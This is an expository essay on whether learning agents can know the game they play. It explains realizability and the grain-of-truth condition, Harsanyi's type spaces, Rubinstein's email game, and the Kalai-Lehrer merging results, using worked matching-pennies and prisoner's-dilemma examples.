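# Can an agent know the game it plays? Realizability and the line between agent and environment when other agents are modelled

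## What does it mean to know the game one is playing?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which the outcome for each participant depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The participants may be people, firms, states or computer programs. To choose well, a participant needs some idea of what the others will do, and probability theory gives a standard account of how to form one. The participant starts with a set of possibilities, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. This account normally assumes that the truth is somewhere in the set, which machine learning researchers call realizability.

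An agent that learns about a coin or the weather can make this assumption without contradiction, even if it turns out to be wrong. But when two agents are learning about each other, what each does depends on what it believes about the other, and a set of possibilities that looked complete can leave out the behaviour it produces. This difficulty has led some researchers to question the division between agent and environment, which game theory shares with reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards).

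### Two games

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants the outcome. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The matcher wins if the sides match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Each cell below gives the matcher's payoff first.

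| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Matcher shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Here each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

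A best response is a choice that maximizes a player's expected payoff, given what the others do or what the player believes they do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response whatever the other player does, because it earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In matching pennies, the matcher's best response depends on the probability q that the mismatcher shows heads. The matcher's expected payoff is q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so heads is best when q is above one half and tails is best when q is below it. When q is exactly one half, heads and tails do equally well.

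A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. If one player favours a side, the opponent can exploit this, but gains little if the bias is small. For example, if the mismatcher shows heads 52% of the time and the matcher randomizes evenly, the matcher could gain only 0.02 by switching to heads, and the mismatcher could gain nothing by changing. This pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε equal to 0.02, meaning that no player can gain more than 0.02 by changing only its own strategy.

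The meaning of the randomizing is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes two readings: the players may actually leave their choice to a random device, or the probabilities may represent their opponents' uncertainty about a definite choice. A player in the equilibrium of matching pennies has, after all, no positive reason to randomize, since heads and tails have the same expected payoff.

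When players meet repeatedly, they can base each action on the history, which is the record of play so far. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. If two players with two actions each play three rounds and see every move, each player may face 21 histories (one before the first round, four before the second and sixteen before the third). Each therefore has 2²¹ strategies, over two million, even without randomizing. In games without a last round, players usually discount the future, so a payoff one round later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1.

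### Beliefs about an opponent

A player that does not know its opponent's strategy can start with a hypothesis class, which is the set of strategies it considers possible, and a prior, which gives each of them a positive probability before play begins. After each observation, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then divides by the average probability of the observation across all hypotheses, weighted by their old probabilities.

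Suppose a matcher believes that the mismatcher is either biased, showing heads with probability 3/4 in every round, or fair, showing heads with probability 1/2, and gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/2. It then predicts heads with probability 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8. If heads comes up, the weight of the biased hypothesis rises to (1/2 × 3/4) ÷ 5/8 = 0.6, and the predicted probability of heads in the next round rises to 0.65. After three heads in a row, the weight is 27/35, or about 0.77. If the mismatcher is one of these two kinds, the weight of the right hypothesis will approach 1 as the rounds go on.

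Now suppose that the mismatcher alternates between heads and tails. Each pair of rounds multiplies the odds in favour of the biased hypothesis by 3/4, so the matcher becomes more and more confident that it faces a fair coin, which nobody can predict. It wins half the rounds against an opponent that it could beat every time. The matcher updates its beliefs correctly, but its hypothesis class doesn't include the alternating strategy.

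Realizability rules this out by assumption. In *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant define realizability as the assumption that the prior gives at least some probability to the environment that really generates the observations. Game theorists call this property a grain of truth when players' priors have it with respect to one another, and they use it as a premise in theorems about learning.

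In a game that never ends, a player cannot secure realizability by including every strategy, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many. The player has to choose which to include. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, where they note that the class of all strategies seems to meet every requirement but there is usually no useful prior over it.

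The standard example of an agent whose hypothesis class leaves out as little as possible is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The class contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, which includes every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment's weight in such a universal prior as 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose description is ten bits shorter than another's therefore starts with about a thousand times the weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward over the whole future. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful as a theoretical limit, an agent with unbounded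 computing power that can learn almost anything.

AIXI is a dualistic agent, formally defined as separate from its environment and connected to it only through actions and observations. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so a complete model of that world would have to include the agent itself.

### Knowing the rules and knowing the opponent

A player may not know the rules of the game (who the players are, what they can do, and what follows from each combination of actions) or its own payoffs. It may know these but not what the other players want and believe, or it may know all of that but not their strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds uncertainty about which moves the others have already made, but in the two games here the players see the result of every round.

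Textbook analyses often assume that the rules and all the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. How much this helps a player predict the others depends on the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows the other's payoffs, and knows that the other maximizes them, can conclude that the other will defect. In matching pennies, knowing that the mismatcher wants the coins to differ helps little in predicting which side it will show. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom the encyclopedia quotes, made the general point that other agents' acts are simply facts about an uncertain world, and that their payoffs matter to a player only because they help predict those acts.

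In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer model players who each know their own payoffs and start with subjective beliefs about the others' strategies. A player need not know the others' payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues remark that this information would be of no use in this setting, because the player does not assume that the others choose well.

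Such a player needs to know the combination of the rules and everyone else's strategies. Together, these define a single rule that gives, for each history and each action of the player, the probabilities of what it will observe next. This rule is the player's subjective environment, which Meulemans and colleagues call the personal environment. Suppose there is one opponent, whose moves are visible, and π₂(b | h) is the probability that the opponent takes action b after history h. Then a player that takes action a observes b with probability π₂(b | h) and receives the payoff for a and b in the table.

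The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much the rules of a game leave undetermined. The next table gives the player's payoffs in the first four rounds for three ways of playing against each of four opponents. The grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Tit for tat cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move.

| Opponent's strategy | Player always cooperates | Player always defects | Player defects once, then cooperates |
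|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 2, 2 |
| Always defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Grim trigger | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Tit for tat | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 2, 2 |

The rules and both players' payoff tables are the same in every row, but the best responses differ. Against the two unconditional opponents, the player should always defect. Against grim trigger, permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − γ) and permanent defection is worth 3 + γ/(1 − γ). These are equal when γ is one half, so a player who cares more about the future, with γ above one half, should cooperate. The same threshold holds against tit for tat.

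A player that has cooperated from the start has seen the same history against three of the four opponents, and further cooperation will never reveal which of the three it faces. A single defection would narrow the possibilities, but it would end cooperation for good if the opponent is playing grim trigger. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts from this situation, in which each agent knows how the shared environment behaves but not how the other agents behave.

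### An opponent that is learning too

Wyeth and colleagues prove that a player's subjective environment does not depend on the player's own strategy. The opponent's strategy specifies what to do after every history, so even grim trigger's reaction to a defection is part of the environment from the beginning. In this sense the player faces something fixed that it could in principle learn.

Dependence returns once we consider how the opponent chooses its strategy. If it plays a best response to its beliefs, its strategy depends on what it believes about the player, whose own strategy depends on beliefs about the opponent.

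Suppose the matcher and the mismatcher are both Bayesian learners, and each believes that the other is either biased towards heads or fair, with the same numbers as before. Under both hypotheses the opponent doesn't react to earlier moves, so each learner only needs to maximize its payoff in the current round. The matcher always keeps some weight on the biased hypothesis, so it puts the probability of heads above one half and shows heads in every round. The mismatcher also expects heads, so it shows tails in every round. After ten rounds the matcher has lost ten times and is 99.9% sure that it is playing against a fair coin. Both priors allow only for opponents that randomize, but neither player randomizes, because each is maximizing its payoff against such a prior.

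The natural repair is to add the missing strategies. Suppose the matcher gets a third hypothesis, "always tails", and the mismatcher gets "always heads", with equal weight on all three. The matcher now puts the probability of heads at 5/12, so it shows tails. It wins because it is right about the mismatcher, which still shows tails in every round. The mismatcher is as wrong as before, because the matcher has changed its strategy. If the mismatcher now gets "always tails" as a fourth hypothesis, again with equal weights, it shows tails once, sees tails, and switches to heads. The matcher gives no weight to that strategy. Meulemans and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which any enlargement of one player's class can change its best response, and the new best response may lie outside the other player's class. Preventing this would require hypothesis classes that already contain the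 best responses to beliefs about them.

Demski and Garrabrant therefore distinguish the two settings. With a single learner, realizability may be unrealistic, but one can usually assume it consistently, whereas in a game the assumption itself may be inconsistent. Nash equilibrium restores consistency. If each player in matching pennies knows that the other randomizes evenly, both are right and neither has a reason to change. The objection in MIRI's essay is that Nash equilibrium does this by telling the players what their world looks like, which leaves open how a player that had to learn about its opponent could come to know it. Kalai and Lehrer had already made a practical version of this objection in *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (1993), where they pointed out that applying Nash equilibrium means supposing that players have objective knowledge of the game and of their opponents' strategies,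 which they often lack.

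## Why does game theory assume that the players know the game?

A firm that sets a price often does not know its rival's costs, so it cannot work out what the rival earns from each pair of prices. The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought it a major deficiency of game theory that it dealt almost entirely with players without such gaps in their knowledge. He attributed the slow progress on other games to an infinite regress in the players' beliefs. Firm 1's price depends on its beliefs about firm 2's costs, and also on its beliefs about what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, because firm 2's beliefs affect firm 2's price. If beliefs are probabilities, firm 1 needs a probability distribution over firm 2's probability distributions, then a distribution over distributions of that kind, and so on without end.

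Harsanyi solved this problem by replacing the game that the players do not know with a larger game that they do know. Most later work in economics on private information uses this method.

### Harsanyi's lottery

The method first turns every kind of ignorance about the rules into ignorance about payoffs. A player who does not know what a combination of strategies leads to, or how much another player values the result, does not know the other's payoffs. If a player does not know which strategies another player has, the method treats every strategy as available, but gives those the other lacks a prohibitively low payoff. For example, an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has can suppose that the enemy could fire any number, but would suffer a prohibitive loss from firing more than it has.

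Harsanyi then collects everything that a player knows privately, including its payoffs and its beliefs about the others, into the player's type. Before anyone acts, Nature draws each player's type from a joint probability distribution. (Nature is game theory's name for a source of chance moves with no payoffs of its own.) Each player knows the distribution and its own type, but not the others' types. The players are like card players who know the deck and the rules but cannot see one another's hands.

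Suppose two firms each decide whether to invest in a joint project. A firm that stays out gets 0. A keen firm gets 2 if both invest and −2 if it invests alone. A reluctant firm loses 1 whenever it invests, so it stays out whatever the other does. Nature draws the types with these probabilities:

| | Firm 2 is keen | Firm 2 is reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 is keen** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Firm 1 is reluctant** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

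If firm 1 is keen, the probability it gives to firm 2 also being keen is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If it also expects keen firms to invest, then investing is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, which is better than staying out. Firm 2 can reason the same way, so it is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game for both firms to follow "invest if keen, stay out if reluctant". It is also an equilibrium for both firms always to stay out, because a keen firm that invested alone would certainly lose 2.

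The four numbers in the table determine every level of the regress. A keen firm 1 is 80% sure that firm 2 is keen, and a keen firm 2 is 80% sure that firm 1 is keen. A keen firm 1 is therefore 80% sure that firm 2 is 80% sure that firm 1 is keen, and we can compute further levels in the same way.

The larger game can replace the original only if each type's beliefs equal the conditional probabilities that the table implies. If a reluctant firm 2 believed that firm 1 was keen with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the other beliefs stayed the same, no table could produce all of them. Harsanyi called beliefs consistent when a single distribution can generate them, and he built his main theory on that case. His colleague Reinhard Selten suggested a variant that does not require consistency. It treats each type as a separate player, so the example would have four potential firms, and the lottery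 would select two of them.

### A space for every belief

The types in the example have only the beliefs listed in the table. A real firm might be 70% sure that its rival is keen, and a modeller who omits this type makes the same mistake as a learner whose hypothesis class is too small. Mertens and Zamir (1985) showed how to avoid this mistake in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*. They formalized Harsanyi's infinite regress and proved that one space of types can contain all the beliefs the players might have. Brandenburger and Dekel (1993) gave a more elementary construction in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*.

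The construction starts with a set S of possible values for whatever the players are uncertain about, such as the firms' costs. A player's first-order belief is a probability distribution over S. Its second-order belief is a joint distribution over S and the other player's first-order beliefs, its third-order belief also covers the other's second-order beliefs, and so on. The complete list is called a belief hierarchy. A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree. For example, if a firm's first-order belief assigns probability 0.8 to the rival being keen, its second-order belief must imply the same probability.

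Brandenburger and Dekel prove that a coherent hierarchy determines a single probability distribution over S and the other player's whole hierarchy. They use a standard theorem that consistent probabilities for every finite part of an infinite list determine the probabilities for the entire list. In *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, Oyama (2015) gives the technical condition that S must meet, which finite sets and the real line both satisfy.

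A coherent player might still suspect that the other is incoherent, so Brandenburger and Dekel require common knowledge that both are coherent. If T is the set of hierarchies that remain and Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, then T corresponds one to one with Δ(S × T). Every type has a distribution over the facts and the other player's types, and every such distribution belongs to some type. Because nothing further needs to be added, game theorists call T the universal type space. Heifetz and Samet proved in 1998 that a universal space exists even without the topological assumptions in the earlier proofs, although without them a coherent hierarchy does not always describe a type.

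### Do the players know the larger model?

Harsanyi's players know the distribution from which Nature draws their types. He interpreted this distribution as the beliefs that an outside observer would hold if they had all the information the players share and none of their private information. This makes the assumption easier to accept, but it still requires the players to share a good deal.

Robert Aumann argued that at least part of this knowledge follows from how the model is defined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) brought into game theory a kind of model with a set of possible states of the world and, for each player, a partition that groups together the states the player cannot tell apart. His definition of common knowledge seems to require that the players know one another's partitions. Aumann replied that a state, by definition,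 describes everything relevant, including what each player knows.

Suppose that a coin has landed, and Bob does not know whether Ann has looked at it. A model with two states, heads and tails, cannot represent Bob's doubt, but a model with four states can, if each state specifies both how the coin landed and whether Ann looked. Bob cannot tell any of the four apart. Ann can tell heads from tails in the two states where she looked, but not in the two where she did not. Bob now knows Ann's partition, and is uncertain about what she knows only because he does not know which state is the true one. If Ann wonders whether Bob suspects her of looking, the modeller can split the states again. On this view, if a player does not know another's partition, the modeller has described the states too coarsely. Brandenburger and Dekel reach a similar conclusion for probabilistic beliefs, that the assumption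 loses no generality if the states include the players' types and it is common knowledge that everyone is coherent.

The splitting ends for probabilistic beliefs under the conditions above, but one objection is that it may never end for knowledge, which is what Aumann's partitions describe. Heifetz and Samet found that no universal space exists for models of knowledge. Aumann obtained a positive result in 1999 by using a formal logic of knowledge, so whether the splitting ends depends on which distinctions the model has to capture.

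Aumann's argument also does not cover probabilities, so Harsanyi's common distribution is an extra assumption. Ann and Bob could know each other's partitions and still begin with different priors over the four states. The universal type space contains many types whose beliefs no single distribution could generate, like those of the reluctant firm that gave the wrong number.

The existence of the universal space does not guarantee realizability. The space usually has uncountably many types, so, as with strategies, a prior cannot give positive probability to every type. Firm 2's actual type is in the space, but firm 1 may give it probability zero.

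Finally, a type is not yet a strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theorists who use Harsanyi's method conventionally assume that every player chooses optimally, so that beliefs about payoffs settle beliefs about everything else. In the investment example they do not settle enough, since a keen firm that knows the whole table still cannot tell whether other keen firms invest. A modeller can include the strategies among the uncertain facts in S. The model then describes what the players expect of one another, but it no longer explains why they expect it. (A state that describes everything must also describe the player's own act, which raises a separate problem for an agent that is still deciding.)

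### A belief that no one can hold

If the universal type space contains every possible belief, it is natural to ask whether some of these beliefs contradict themselves. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), found one that does:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Here, a player's assumption is their strongest belief, the one that implies all their other beliefs. If Ann considers states 1 and 2 possible for Bob, and no others, she assumes that he is in state 1 or 2. She also believes that he is in state 1, 2 or 3, but she does not assume it.

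Either Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong or she does not. If she does, what she takes Bob to assume is true, so she should not believe that it is wrong. If she does not, what she takes Bob to assume is false, so she should believe that it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann cannot have this belief about what Bob assumes.

The theorem concerns models in which each player has a set of states, and a player's state determines which of the other's states the player considers possible. Brandenburger and Keisler call such a model complete for a language if each player can assume every statement about the other that is expressible in that language and true in at least one state. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which is the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some".

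A simple count gives a weaker version of this result. If Bob has three states, they form seven nonempty sets, and Ann needs at least seven states to be able to assume each of them. Bob then needs at least 127 states to do the same for Ann's seven, and so on, so the two players never both have enough states. The same is true of infinite sets of states. However, a language with countably many sentences can describe only countably many of the sets, so counting does not rule out a complete model for it, but the sentence about Ann and Bob does.

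The theorem is consistent with the universal type space, because the two results mean different things by "every belief". The universal space has a type for every probability distribution over the facts and the other player's types, but it need not have a type whose strongest belief is exactly the set defined by a given logical formula. Brandenburger and Keisler construct complete models for languages without negation. In these models a player can assume any compact set of the other's states (a topological class that includes all finite sets). The states in which Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong do not form a compact set, so Bob cannot assume that he is facing one of them, and the paradox does not arise. Complete models also exist if the players need only believe each possible statement instead of assuming it, or if only one player has to be able to assume everything.

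These restrictions matter if the players are meant to reason as well as the theorist. Brandenburger and Keisler argue that players should have the same tools as the analyst. If so, a player can think about some statements that it cannot assume. They leave open whether any logic can express rationality and belief in others' rationality and still have a complete model for every game.

### Almost common knowledge

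Players might not need common knowledge if a close approximation were good enough. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gives an example in which it isn't. Two players each choose A or B, and there are two possible states, a and b. With one choice of numbers, the payoffs are:

| Choices | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose A** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **Both choose B** | 0 each | 2 each |
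| **One chooses A, the other B** | 0 for A, −3 for B | 0 for A, −3 for B |

Let state b have probability 0.4. Only player 1 learns the state. If the state is b, player 1's computer sends player 2 a message, player 2's computer automatically sends a confirmation, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when a message is lost. Each player then sees how many messages its own computer has sent. This number is the player's type in Harsanyi's sense.

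In an equilibrium where player 1 chooses A in state a, player 2 also chooses A after receiving nothing. Player 2 receives nothing if the state is a (probability 0.6) or if it is b and the first message gets lost (probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004), so state a is then more than 99% likely.

Now suppose the state is b, and player 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. So player 1 believes with probability about 0.5025 that player 2 received nothing, in which case player 2 chooses A. For player 1, choosing B is worth at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3, or about −0.51, while choosing A is worth 0, so player 1 chooses A. Player 2 faces the same odds after sending one confirmation and hearing nothing back, and chooses A for the same reason. This argument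 applies to every number of messages, so both players always choose A.

In state b there is a 90% chance that at least ten messages arrive. Both players then know that the state is b, know that the other knows it, and so on through several levels. Yet they do no better than they would without messages. Always choosing A gives each player an average of 1.2, whereas with common knowledge of the state they could get 2 every time.

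The players in this example know the larger game perfectly, including the chance that a message gets lost, but they lack common knowledge of the state. This matters for the universal type space too. Mertens and Zamir proved that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game of their kind, but Rubinstein's example shows that players whose beliefs agree with common knowledge through a thousand levels may still behave quite differently from players who have it. Hellwig (2016) proved that Mertens and Zamir's correspondence between hierarchies and beliefs also holds under stricter definitions of closeness, which prevent small changes in beliefs from having such large effects on behaviour.

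Rubinstein's result holds for some ways of communicating but not others. *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic timing of messages and to more than two players. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a version in which a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate on B if messages rarely fail. If the mediator sends each player one message in state b, and each message has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, a player who receives one is 99% sure that the other did too. If both choose B when they get a message, B has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95. The players can coordinate without common knowledge of the state because each can be confident about what the other will do.

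### Probabilities over acts

The player in this last example needs only the probability that the other will choose B. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) took this position about games in general. They argued that in a game played once, a player's other opinions matter only through their effect on its probabilities for what the opponent will do, and the player can average over everything else.

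In the investment example, a keen firm that thinks the other firm will invest with probability q expects a payoff of 2q − 2(1 − q) from investing, so it should invest if q is above one half. It may arrive at a q of 0.8 by thinking that the other firm is keen with probability 0.8 and that keen firms always invest, or by being certain that the other firm is keen but thinking that keen firms invest only 80% of the time. The decision is the same in both cases, and the firm can make it without a common distribution or a universal type space.

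Harsanyi, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this throws away the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Suppose firm 1 learns that firm 2 is reluctant. A rational firm 2 will stay out, because it would lose by investing, whatever firm 1 does. But Kadane and Larkey's rule still allows firm 1 to keep q at 0.8, invest, and lose 2. Harsanyi added that his approach can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect each other to be completely rational.

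Kadane and Larkey can answer that firm 1 is free to use this information when it chooses the probability q. But their rule does not specify how, so q, which determines the whole decision, remains unexplained. Harsanyi's alternative explains q well when the other firm is reluctant. It explains less when both firms are known to be keen, because investing and staying out are then both equilibrium choices, and rationality alone does not determine q. If the firms meet repeatedly, each can try to estimate q from the other's past choices, although its own choices may affect what the other does next.

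## When do players learn to predict one another?

Two firms that interact repeatedly can learn about each other from their actions. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that such learning can replace much of the knowledge that Harsanyi assumed players had. If each player's initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, Bayesian updating leads to accurate predictions, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

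### What the players know

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players endlessly repeat a game with finitely many actions. Each player knows its own payoffs and strategy, and sees what everyone did in every earlier round (perfect monitoring). It has a prior over the others' strategies, and if it has several opponents, it treats their strategies as independent of one another. It uses a strategy that maximizes its expected discounted payoff given these beliefs.

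Players do not need to share a prior or know one another's payoffs or discount factors. All of them maximize, but none needs to know that the others do. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Leike and colleagues mistakenly claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

The players also experiment only if they expect the information to be worth more than the reward they give up to get it, whereas many learning programs occasionally take an action just to find out what happens.

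### Grim triggers with different dates

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every strategy is a variant of grim trigger. A player cooperates up to some date, or forever, and defects for good once either player has defected. The strategies differ only in that date.

With the payoffs from the first section and a discount factor of 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 20 to each player and permanent mutual defection 10. Suppose a player gives a probability of one third each to an opponent that first defects in round 2, in round 3 or never. If the player defects at once, it gets 3 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + 9 = 12. If it waits until round 2, it gets 2 in the first round. In the second round it gets 1 if the opponent also defects and 3 otherwise, and then 1 in every later round. The total is 2 + 0.9 × (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3) + 8.1 = 12.2.

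The player can also cooperate until the other defects. This is worth 2 + 0 + 8.1 = 10.1 against the opponent that defects in round 2, about 11.1 against the one that defects in round 3, and 20 against the one that never defects first. The average is about 13.7, which makes this strategy the best choice. Waiting until round 3 or later and then defecting first is worth less, because it ends cooperation with the only opponent that would have kept cooperating.

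The next table shows how the player's beliefs change if the opponent keeps cooperating. The last two columns give expected payoffs from the given round onward.

| Round | Weights on round 2, round 3, never | Predicted probability of cooperation | Value of cooperating until the other defects | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 13.7 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 13.0 | 11.3 |
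| 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| 4 and later | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 20.0 | 12.0 |

The player learns nothing from the first round, because all three possible opponents cooperate in it. Cooperation in round 2 rules out the first hypothesis, and cooperation in round 3 rules out the second. If both players have this prior, both cooperate forever, and each is certain of the other's strategy after three rounds.

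The best response here is one of the three strategies the players consider possible, but with other weights it may not be. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, defecting at once is still worth 12.0, while waiting until round 2 is worth 11.2 and cooperating until the other defects is worth 10.6. Two players with these weights would both defect in round 1. Both had given this probability zero, so updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

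Kalai and Lehrer's class avoids this problem because it includes every date. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so a player can do no better than to defect too. Before that, the player only chooses when to defect first, if ever, and each of these choices is a strategy in the class. As Wyeth and colleagues note, this holds for any prior over the class. But the class is small (it excludes tit for tat, for example), and the argument relies on the players knowing that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

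### Leaving room for the truth

In the example with equal weights, each player gives a probability of one third to the strategy the other uses. This is a grain of truth, and it means that the probability the player gives to any event is at least one third of the true probability. In general, if the true strategies have weight w, the player's probability for any event is at least w times the true one.

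The theorem requires only absolute continuity, which means that every event with positive probability under the real strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. For example, suppose a mismatcher shows heads with probability 1/2 + 1/(4t) in round t (3/4 in round 1, 5/8 in round 2), while the matcher is certain that each round is a fair coin flip. The matcher's beliefs contain no grain of truth, because the matcher underestimates the probability of a long enough run of heads by an arbitrarily large factor. Absolute continuity still holds, because the bias shrinks fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite.

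The condition also covers events that no finite record can settle, such as "both players cooperate forever", so it is stricter than giving every finite history a positive probability, which is all a player needs to apply Bayes' rule. The matcher in the first section, who believed the coin was either fair or biased towards heads, gave every finite history a positive probability. But its prior probability for "tails forever" was zero, and it then saw tails in every round.

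### The merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem in 1962 that shows how absolute continuity leads to accurate prediction. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* presents it as a result about two people who start with different beliefs and watch the same endless stream of data. We can apply it to a game by comparing the probabilities a player expects with those the real strategies generate. If absolute continuity holds, then with probability 1 the two become arbitrarily close and stay close. This applies to all future events at once, so the player's error eventually becomes small for every event, however distant.

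It is easier to see why the errors disappear when the player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. The ratio of the true probability of the history so far to the probability the player gave it starts at 1 and can never exceed 1/w. But whenever the player's forecast for the next round is wrong, the logarithm of this ratio rises on average. If the forecast gets the probability of some event in that round wrong by d, the average rise is at least 2d², by Pinsker's inequality. These average rises can add up to at most ln(1/w), so large errors must become rare. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) base their main proof in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* on the same kind of argument.

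If w is 1/3, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55. So, on average, the player's forecast for the next round is off by more than 0.1 in at most 55 rounds, however long the game lasts. In the grim-trigger example the errors are 1/3 in round 2, 1/2 in round 3 and zero in all other rounds.

Under absolute continuity alone, the ratio has no fixed upper limit, but it converges to a finite value with probability 1. But for the matcher who sees only tails, the predicted probability of tails rises towards one half without reaching it, so the ratio more than doubles every round.

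### Predicting the next round

Absolute continuity is both necessary and sufficient for accurate predictions about the entire future. But a player with a discount factor of 0.9 gains little from predicting the distant future, because all the rounds after the next hundred carry less than 0.003% of the total weight of its payoffs. In 1994, Kalai and Lehrer introduced a weaker kind of merging that, as Huttegger and colleagues explain, concerns only forecasts one step ahead.

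*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) gives an example in which the difference matters. Two players repeat a coordination game in which one chooses top or bottom and the other chooses left or right. Each gets 2 if they play top and left, 1 if they play bottom and right, and nothing otherwise. Each believes that the other randomizes with the same unknown probability in every round, and in one version each considers all values of this probability equally likely.

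The first player expects left with probability 1/2 in round 1. Top is its best response whenever this probability is above 1/3, so it plays top. The second player plays left for the same reason. Seeing each other's choices makes them more confident, so they play top and left in every round, and this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

After 99 rounds, the first player expects left in the next round with probability 100/101, and in all of the next ten rounds with probability 10/11. But the player assigns probability zero to left being played forever, which is what will happen, so absolute continuity fails. The ratio from the merging argument is n + 1 after n rounds, which grows without limit. Its logarithm grows more and more slowly, though, and the errors in the next-round forecasts shrink to zero.

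Sandroni then shows how to repair the beliefs without changing what the players do. Suppose each player keeps its old beliefs for the first 100 rounds and is certain from then on that the other will continue as before. These new beliefs assign probability 1/101 to top and left being played forever, so absolute continuity holds. They match the old beliefs for 100 rounds and are close to them in the near term after that.

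Under an additional assumption about the players' behaviour, Sandroni proves that near-term forecasts and play converge to a Nash equilibrium if and only if a repair of this kind is possible. Absolute continuity is therefore a stronger condition on beliefs than convergence requires, but assuming it does not rule out any observable behaviour that approaches a Nash equilibrium.

### From prediction to equilibrium

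Players who predict each other accurately may still not be in a Nash equilibrium, because merging does not guarantee that they know what would happen if they acted differently. Suppose that two players in the prisoner's dilemma both cooperate unconditionally, and each is certain that the other plays grim trigger. Each best-responds to its belief, since its discount factor is above one half, and correctly predicts the other's every move. But a player that always defected would get 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 30, so their strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

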